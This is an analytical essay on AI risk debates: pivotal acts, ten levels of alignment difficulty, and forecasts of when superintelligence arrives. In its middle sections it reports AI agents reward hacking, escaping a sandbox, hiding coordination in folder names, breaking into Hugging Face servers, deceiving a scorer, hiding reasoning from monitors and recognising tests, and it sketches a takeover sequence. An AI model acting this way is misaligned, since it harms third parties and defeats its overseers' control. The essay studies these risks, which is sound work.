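Yudkowsky dismisses weaker AI because people who already knew how to stop every rival project could do it without advanced AI. In his view, people need advanced AI to find plans that they can't find themselves, and he infers that they will be unable to check those plans. His example is a DNA sequence for proteins that assemble into a tiny factory. No biologist could read the sequence and tell what the factory would build.

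The inference doesn't always hold, since a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. In the 2021 chat, a participant proposed that people could check an AI's arguments for a design without having to produce either themselves. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could fool its readers or manipulate them directly, so they would need a reason to trust it before reading what it wrote.

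The participant proposed a slower approach, in which people would work out the design as they would have without AI and use AI to speed up only the steps they knew how to check. Yudkowsky answered that somebody would steal code from a project that had taken the easy way, and end the world decades before the careful project finished. His answer depends on the lead being short. With fifty years, the careful method might be good enough.

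Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed hardware that would run an AI program only after verifying a mathematical proof that the program obeyed safety limits. He expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce. At the time, a theorem-proving model could prove 56% of the theorems in a standard library. Yudkowsky asked which theorem would need to be proved. A proof about rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic does not show whether the AI is trying to harm anyone.

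AI has since become far better at proofs than Omohundro needed. In "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026), Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page human proof in 24 days. But Yudkowsky's question about what to prove is still open. The wiki entry *Pivotal act* lists theorem proving as falling short of a pivotal act, since it is unclear how anyone would use it to stop other projects. AI's mathematical results therefore strengthen the case that people can check superhuman work in some fields, but they don't show that this work could protect the world.

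Christiano rejects the demand for a single decisive act. He thinks aligned AI can lower the risk in many ways at once, such as by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow. A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly complained that the search for one act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

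Yudkowsky usually replies to modest proposals that they would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. Many small improvements do have to add up to a world where such a lab either cannot build a dangerous system or cannot do much harm with one. Christiano's case is strongest if defenders can use AI about as well as attackers.

The two sides also disagree about how specific an optimist has to be. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Rohin Shah wrote that he spreads his probability over many possible futures and sees no reason to single one out. Another participant replied that almost nobody describes a hopeful future in full, so optimists might be combining features that cannot occur together. Showing that each feature is possible separately would not help, just as pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not show that a number can be both. Shah's approach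 is a sound way to forecast, but people who want to act on a plan have to describe it, and one worked example would show that its parts fit together. If nobody can supply one, that is some evidence that no plan exists, though far from proof.

### Whether coordination could buy the time

One participant in the 2021 chat thought Yudkowsky was describing a failure of coordination, since humanity would be safe if everyone agreed not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that halted all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route". He called the problem technical because he assumed only as much coordination as he considered possible.

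Another suggestion was to make the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky thought this might delay AGI by three months to two years, but he worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason to build AGI first. A participant pointed out that lack of public support had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that public hostility had also ruled out the good uses and driven the science into other countries.

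Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that an AI company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reached AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. A reader objected that demonstrations had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. That ban should be easier to achieve than one on AI, the reader argued, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and there is no giant economic incentive to do the research.

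In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described how states and companies might share the work. Each would make part of the internet more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He was right that dividing the work among many actors does not remove the need for force. But governments can agree on rules and enforce them with some legitimacy, which a company that destroys other people's chips would lack.

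The evidence is mixed. In 2023 the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and governments have shown that they can take the danger seriously. But since 2023 companies have weakened their safety promises, the US administration has turned against efforts to reduce the risk, and no international halt was in force by December 2026.

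### Whether one careless developer is enough

Few people dispute the last premise's claim that some developers will be careless. Its claim that one careless developer would be enough to kill everyone is weaker. A reader of the 2021 transcript pointed out that Russia has thousands of geniuses and a large army but probably could not take over the world. An AI would have to be far above human level to do better, and by then other AIs would be monitoring it.

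Another reader replied by citing the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were few and fought one another, yet they won by recruiting huge numbers of local warriors. People might likewise obey an AI they distrust because they fear someone else's AI more.

Christiano agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm today, but he doubts such an AI would appear in a world like today's. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have radically advanced human research. If research has advanced that far, a careless developer's AI will face much stronger defenders, and one mistake would not necessarily be fatal. Nothing since 2021 has settled this, because no developer has lost control of a system powerful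 enough to test it.

### How MIRI came to seek a halt

MIRI has changed course several times. Its founders originally wanted it to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this belief was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. In December 2020 it announced that the main research it had pursued over the previous three years had largely failed.

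At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It had also gained a little hope in politics. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

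The new strategy is consistent with most of the 2021 argument. MIRI still held that rivals were close and alignment was too slow, and it had become more pessimistic about research. Yudkowsky had already granted in his 2022 list that restraint could lift the deadline if hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. MIRI had considered such a halt too unlikely to plan for, and now considered it worth attempting, though still unlikely. This contradicts the fourth premise as Yudkowsky stated it in 2021, that Earth would never take that route. He had been too confident about politics, and he revised his view when the public's reaction surprised him.

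The revision brought MIRI closer to its critics. A treaty to halt AI would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, because many governments would carry it out and none would need a superhuman AI to do so. Christiano had argued in 2022 that ordinary policy influence had a much better chance of working than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall, though it would have to be unusually successful by historical standards.

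Yudkowsky's own objections from 2021 also apply to the new strategy. He had asked what a delay was for if everyone died at the end of it. He and Nate Soares now answer that people should use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* had suggested something similar in 2022, but wanted to use AGI to make the copies, which would require an AGI that people could already trust. Without AGI, the technology may be decades away, as a reader of MIRI's announcement objected, so the halt might have to last for decades too. Yudkowsky also worried that frightened governments would race to build AGI themselves, and any campaign that tries to alarm them runs that risk.

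If a halt is even barely plausible and could lead somewhere safe, the position is winnable, however poor the odds. MIRI still defends only a narrower part of the 2021 verdict, that alignment research will not succeed in time unless governments stop the race.

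## How hard alignment is

MIRI's verdict depends on alignment being too hard to solve before somebody builds superintelligence. Researchers disagree widely about how hard it is. Some think today's training methods are nearly good enough, while others doubt that any method could work.

Sammy Martin arranged these views on a scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). He started from a sketch by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who compared the possible difficulty of alignment to projects such as building a working steam engine or settling P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science. Martin asks which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

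### The ten levels

| Level | What would be enough | Why the previous level's technique would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alignment by default: developers only have to avoid setting plainly bad goals | |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate the AI's behavior in many situations | Crude instructions miss unusual cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: an AI adds ratings that imitate human ones | Human ratings are too few and too unclear |
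| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they could not judge alone | The AI learns to please its raters, not to do what they want |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers have helped to improve | People cannot devise good enough oversight by themselves |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the AI's internal workings | The AI deceives even when feedback on its behavior is perfect |
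| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained AI | The AI hides its deception from the inspection tools |
| 8 | A theory, worked out beforehand, of how AI generalizes from its training | Problems appear too suddenly, or only after release |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that does not use deep learning | No change to a deep-learning system can align it |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

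At levels 1 to 3, developers can align AI by correcting the behavior they see. This could work if AI tends to learn simple, honest strategies even where dishonest ones would earn slightly better ratings. People could still misuse such an AI, and companies could still train it to pursue crude targets like a higher share price.

From level 4 on, good behavior is no longer good evidence of alignment. Martin adopts AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra's assumption that if an AI understands its own situation and gets perfect ratings from people, it has probably learned to predict what they will approve of instead of learning the goal they had in mind. Better supervision can still correct this at levels 4 and 5. At level 6, developers also need interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to find signs of deception such as long calculation on a simple question. At level 7, the AI evades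 those tools too, but developers can still contain it and learn from its failures.

Levels 8 to 10 assume what Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities grow so suddenly that existing alignment techniques stop working. Experiments would then come too late or be too dangerous to run.

The levels are ordered by difficulty but not evenly spaced. Martin guessed that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. In 2023 he placed the techniques companies were using between levels 2 and 3, and said substantial research was under way on levels 4 to 6.

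How hard alignment is also depends on what the aligned AI has to do. Jan Leike has argued that nobody knows a technique that would work on AI of unlimited capability, but that people need only one good enough to align an AI that can do alignment research. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could stop every rival project, which would have to be far more capable. The two could therefore disagree about the difficulty level even if they agreed on how well each technique works. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's article, explicitly ties difficulty to the "high impact tasks" that people want AI to perform.

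### Difficulty, takeover risk and present behavior

Takeover risk depends on more than how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of being easy and a 20% chance of being very hard, and that racing developers would lose control of their AI in 10% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones. The risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. If governments would stop development in half of the hard cases, the risk falls to 17% without alignment becoming any easier.

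The scale also does not measure how well current models behave. Martin thought that GPT-4 might need only level 2 or 3 techniques, while its successor might need level 5. On this view, developers have to keep their techniques ahead of what each new model requires, and a well-behaved model shows only that those techniques have been sufficient so far.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be and what the company would do in each. In the optimistic scenario, RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic's safety work would then mostly speed up beneficial uses of AI, and the company might turn to helping policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would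 look for safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them to other developers. At the easier end of this scenario, the company could make steady progress by refining Constitutional AI, while at the harder end interpretability would be its most promising approach.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's task would be to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and to persuade the world's institutions to stop. If the problem were nearly impossible, people could halt AI progress and work on safety in the meantime.

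These scenarios call for conflicting actions. Improving models with RLHF does good if alignment is easy, but if it is very hard, the same work makes dangerous systems more useful and hides their faults. Anthropic concedes that the worst cases may look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful AI exists, and concludes that people should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence otherwise. That rule is hard to reconcile with selling ever more capable models. Anthropic defends doing so by arguing that many safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models.

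### Reasons to think it is easier than feared

An observation is evidence about how hard alignment is only if it is more likely at some levels of difficulty than at others. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or very hard, and then sees a model behave well. If the chance of good behavior is 95% when alignment is easy and 90% when it is very hard, the probability that alignment is easy rises only from 50% to about 51%.

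Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers whose optimism went much further than that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so he is in effect judging that existing techniques will probably be enough. Both men became more optimistic before the security incident of July 2026.

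One reason for optimism is that language models learn from human writing. In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models first learn to predict human text, and in doing so they come to understand what people value. This lets Anthropic train Claude with written principles that use words like "harmful".

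This is strong evidence against the old worry that people could never explain to an AI what they want. It does little to distinguish level 3 from level 4, because an AI that only tells its raters what they want to hear also needs to understand human values very well. To tell the levels apart, researchers would have to see whether models act on that understanding when doing so means losing a reward.

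Garriga-Alonso and Leike also expect, as Christiano did in 2022, that developers can learn from mistakes and improve their safeguards as AI capabilities gradually rise. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because each one needs a lot of capital, improves fairly slowly during training, and is only somewhat better than the last. Researchers practise on deliberately misaligned AI systems, which they now call "model organisms".

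Gradual progress is evidence against level 8, where dangerous abilities appear too fast for anyone to respond. But progress has become less gradual. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano in November 2026 cited a Center for AI Safety test built from jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. He said AI had gone from doing fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably to about 40% in a year. Developers can still correct mistakes at that speed, but they have fewer months to study each model before a much better one replaces it.

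Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, despite receiving less effort than he had hoped. This is better evidence than good behavior alone, because those methods are the ones that matter at levels 4 and 5. But researchers tested them on models that people could still mostly understand, and Greenblatt expects much of this success to break down once models are far above human level. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

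Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for faults in the company's alignment methods, makes a similar distinction. He wrote in 2025 that if developers only had to train away bad behavior that is easy to detect, alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine, and he did not expect them to fail. He thinks the crucial problem is supervising systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do in general. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger wrote that he and others there earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that he put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade.

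Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Hubinger's figure does not imply a particular level of difficulty for alignment. Someone could believe alignment is only moderately hard and still give the same figure, because companies in a hurry may fail to do the work.

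### How rewarding high scores can produce deception

The most detailed recent argument that alignment is still hard is in Christiano's Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He and Wiblin published them with an introduction. Christiano helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself. He said the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He has no model that produces a number, but he thinks the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies.

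His argument starts from ordinary training. Developers give an AI a task, score the result, and adjust the AI to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Sometimes the AI can earn the score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can penalize only the cheating they catch, so the AI may learn either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways that nobody notices.

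A simple calculation shows when an AI scores higher by cheating than by working honestly. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h*, earning 1 point for success and 0 for failure. A cheat earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses *L* points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *c*. Cheating then earns 1 − *c*(1 + *L*) points on average and honesty earns *h*, so cheating scores higher whenever *c* is below (1 − *h*)/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, the grader has to catch more than 10% of cheats for honesty to score higher on a task the AI solves honestly 80% of the time, and more than half on an impossible task.

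Training can therefore go wrong if developers set tasks that are too hard, or if the AI becomes better at avoiding detection than the grader is at catching it. Developers can fix the first problem fairly easily by giving half a point for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible, because the grader then needs to catch only a quarter of the cheats. Keeping the detection rate from falling as AI becomes more capable is much harder, and whether developers can do it largely determines whether alignment belongs at levels 2 and 3 or higher.

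In the last part of the argument, the AI is so capable that its human supervisors are the main obstacle to a high score. An AI pursuing that score would then do better by distracting people or hacking their monitoring systems. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone or to start out wanting to rule. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI* reports the sequence Christiano described, in which AI systems take control of one company, spread across the internet to other organizations, and win people over to their side.

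Christiano thinks the available fixes are promising but partial. One is to have weaker, more trusted models supervise stronger ones, and another is to read the reasoning that models write down as they work. Nobody has yet shown that either will keep working. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes him saying that RLHF "will probably break down at some point". His Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

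Combining several partial fixes helps less if they share a weakness. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous behavior will together miss only 0.1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they all fail for the same reason. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute warned on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that current methods might all fail for the same essential reason. He is still fairly optimistic that alignment has a solution and that people will have found it in 50, 100 or a thousand years.

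The early steps of Christiano's argument would hold at almost any level of difficulty. Even if alignment were easy, an AI would probably learn to cheat if developers kept rewarding it for cheating. The levels differ in what happens after developers notice the cheating and try to correct it.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

An accident that OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how far this kind of behavior had already gone. In May and June, the company was training new research models, with many copies, or agents, working on separate tasks. In many of these tasks, the agents were not supposed to contact one another or access the internet, but they could use an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12, one agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, another found a way to reach the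 internet through the server.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who responded when the server failed in early July did not realize what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' message board, and testing resumed. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. By July 8, agents stuck on such tasks had rebuilt the board by writing messages in folder names.

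Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported on what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the board, and within four hours they could work out the hidden string for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string. They spent the following days trying to deceive the scorer.

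About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn more about the scorer. On July 10 one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and several previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents had found the string, so none of this could have raised their scores.

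Many agents could tell that they were going too far. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Evidently the problem was not a lack of understanding of human values, which weakens any argument for optimism based on understanding alone.

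Cotra argued in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Large numbers of agents had cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them. Some had accepted failure on their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts her team studied, an agent had disguised commands as different ones to fool the scorer, but people read the same transcripts. She expects that another similar jump could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

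A reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were only trying very hard to finish their tasks and found it useful to communicate and hide information. This explains most of what happened, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of success. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks and believes the habit spread, which may partly explain that behavior. Developers could test the simpler explanation by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible. If it is correct, most of the hacking should disappear.

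The incident alone is little help in judging which level is right. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, and even Martin's level 1 allows for disasters when developers carelessly reward the wrong thing. The company had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It later found that ChatGPT's system prompt and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. Its monitors for written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is evidence against these particular models already being at level 7, where models hide from every inspection tool, but it is little evidence about their successors.

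### How far the cheating spreads

Anthropic tested the effects of bad training more directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated inventively on graded tasks. It still refused to escape onto the internet or help ordinary users plan terrorism. But it would do such things if the researchers said it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

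Hacker Opus suggests that the effects of training can stay within one kind of situation, which complicates an earlier finding. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became malicious in general, praising Hitler and recommending theft. Some researchers, including Yudkowsky, saw this as a hopeful sign, because a little good training might likewise make a model broadly good. If the effects stay within one kind of situation, that limits the damage from cheating but may also limit the benefits of teaching good values. A model could be kind in conversation and ruthless whenever it expects a score, and much of the work that companies want to hand over to AI, including AI research, looks more like a graded task than a conversation.

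By December 2026 the newest models cheated much less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat each day would do so nearly once a day on average.

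The low rates show that developers can reduce cheating when they try, as they should be able to at levels 2 and 3. At the harder levels, the measured rate might also fall because the models had learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers look for. Researchers could separate the levels better by keeping some kinds of cheating out of training. If those kinds also became rare, that would suggest that the models had learned honesty rather than just memorized a list of forbidden tricks.

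### Models that recognize tests

Even a carefully designed test is weak evidence if the model knows it is a test. Irving said that newer models recognize tests more often than older ones did, and that the rate is rising fairly rapidly. Rodriguez (2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could tell that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

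A model is unlikely to recognize its tests at random. A test of whether an AI would seize control of a data center has to be staged, and a capable model may find it easier to spot than an ordinary coding task. If the model behaved perfectly in the tests it recognized, testers could measure a rate of zero for the behavior that worries them most. If it instead recognized a random half of its tests, they would measure half of its true rate of bad behavior and could correct for that by doubling the result.

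Reading a model's reasoning might reveal whether it is pretending, but models are gaining control over what they write there. Hindustan Times reports that the model Astra could fill its written reasoning with remarks about a calm visual scene and still answer a question correctly. Astra reasoned openly on coding problems but hid much of its thinking in tests of whether it would take destructive actions, especially when it knew it was being monitored.

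A model can recognize a test without scheming, just as a well-meaning person can notice that an exam is artificial. Models can also mistake reality for a test, as when an Anthropic model attacked a real company's systems because it wrongly concluded that it was on a simulated internet. A model that suspects a test everywhere may be careless with real systems without intending to deceive anyone.

Test awareness comes with greater capability, so it would appear at nearly every level. The levels differ in how a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about whether it is being tested. Researchers could compare its behavior when it believes it is being tested with its behavior in similar situations it believes are real. If interpretability tools can find the model's internal representation of being tested, researchers might alter it to make the two cases more comparable. If the model behaved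 the same in both, that would support the easier levels. If it behaved worse whenever it believed it was unobserved, and continued to do so after training against this, alignment would need at least level 4.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

OpenAI has tried training models to make "confessions" by rewarding them for completing a task and, separately, for then telling the truth about how they did it. In the company's tests, the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even when the model had broken rules. That is what one would hope for at level 2 or 3. At a harder level, a model might confess only to what it expected people to discover. Researchers could check for this by secretly recording violations that the model has good reason to think are undetectable, then comparing its confessions with the record.

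To test whether alignment is at level 6 or level 7, one team could train a model to have a hidden goal and resist discovery, and another team could look for the goal without knowing what it was. If the second team kept finding such goals as models became more capable, inspection tools might be enough. But a deliberately planted goal may leave clearer traces than one that emerges in training, which would make it easier to find.

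Researchers can also have weak models supervise stronger ones and measure how many errors the supervisors miss as the gap in ability widens. A slow, steady decline in the quality of supervision would let developers estimate how large a gap their methods can handle. If supervision worked well up to some gap and then collapsed, that would be a small-scale version of what level 8 predicts.

Failures can be more informative than successes in all these experiments. An AI that deceives its supervisors would pass many of the same tests as an aligned one, so a pass is only weak evidence of alignment. But if several developers trained their models with great care and deception kept returning in new forms, that would be very surprising if alignment were easy. The accidents of 2026 do not meet this standard, because OpenAI's training rewarded cheating and Anthropic's model had a live internet connection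 by mistake.

No experiment on today's models can rule out levels 8 to 10. Level 8 concerns abilities that those models do not yet have, and level 10 is a claim about every possible method, which only a proof could establish. A single method that worked on a superintelligence would refute level 10, but people would have to build the superintelligence to test the method.

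## Weighing alignment difficulty against the time available

A problem that takes ten years to solve is manageable if people have twenty years and close to hopeless if they have two. Irving's expectation that people will have solved alignment in 50, 100 or 1,000 years is therefore reassuring only if superintelligence is about that far away. In this debate, "time" can mean how long it will be until somebody builds superintelligence, how long takeoff lasts, how long a lead the leader has over its rivals, or how long a deal between governments to slow AI would hold.

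These four periods can't simply be added together. Suppose superintelligence is four years away and takeoff fills the last six months. A leader three months ahead could stretch takeoff to nine months on its own. An agreement that holds for ten years would give everyone fourteen years instead of four.

An agreement that collapses may lead to a shorter takeoff than no agreement. Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that countries would keep making chips during the deal, so if they started racing again they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. He would therefore have them destroy the data centers built since the deal.

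### How soon superintelligence could arrive

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes that somebody would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

The most direct evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to conclusions quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up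 to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

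The forecast depends heavily on what caused the speed-up. Suppose superintelligence is eight years away at the old pace. If the pace has doubled once and stays there, superintelligence is four years away. If the pace doubles again each year because better AI keeps speeding up research, superintelligence is two and a quarter years away.

There is a good case that the speed-up had a one-off cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credits that speed-up to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's jump came in late 2025 and may have come from the same change, made later.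 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress to reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined. METR's interviews and surveys do suggest that AI assistance matters, but METR found the staff's reports hard to interpret.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different measure, the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the piece of text that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on the company's own code, a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

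Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear when the loss is between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

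The new rate may not last. OpenAI credits it mostly to long-term research and investments in computing power, and less to automation. A commenter, gw (2026), proposed in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power nearly all at once. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

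A sceptical essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario implied. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because that finding concerns well-specified tasks and the essay uses little or no Anthropic data.

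If AI is much better at tasks with clear scores than at messy ones, superintelligence may take longer to arrive, but the extra time may not help alignment. An AI can try thousands of ways to lower pretraining loss and see which work. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a method would align a superintelligence, so AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. OpenAI thinks a rush of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could progress fast enough to let them proceed at full speed.

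This evidence makes 2030 a reasonable date to plan for, but it doesn't rule out 2040, particularly if the 2026 jump was a one-off.

### Takeoff, lead time and agreements

The AI Futures Project's dates imply a takeoff of a year or two, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* uses the same range. Takeoff could be shorter if AI can rapidly improve its own software without more chips. One argument against this is that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Some past progress in algorithms would then have depended on growing computing power, and progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts the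 argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

On most of these estimates, the leading developer's lead is shorter than takeoff. Raschka's calculation put the best downloadable model three months behind the best public closed ones. "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. A company considering a pause also has to worry about other closed developers, which may be closer behind it, though its own unreleased models give it some extra time.

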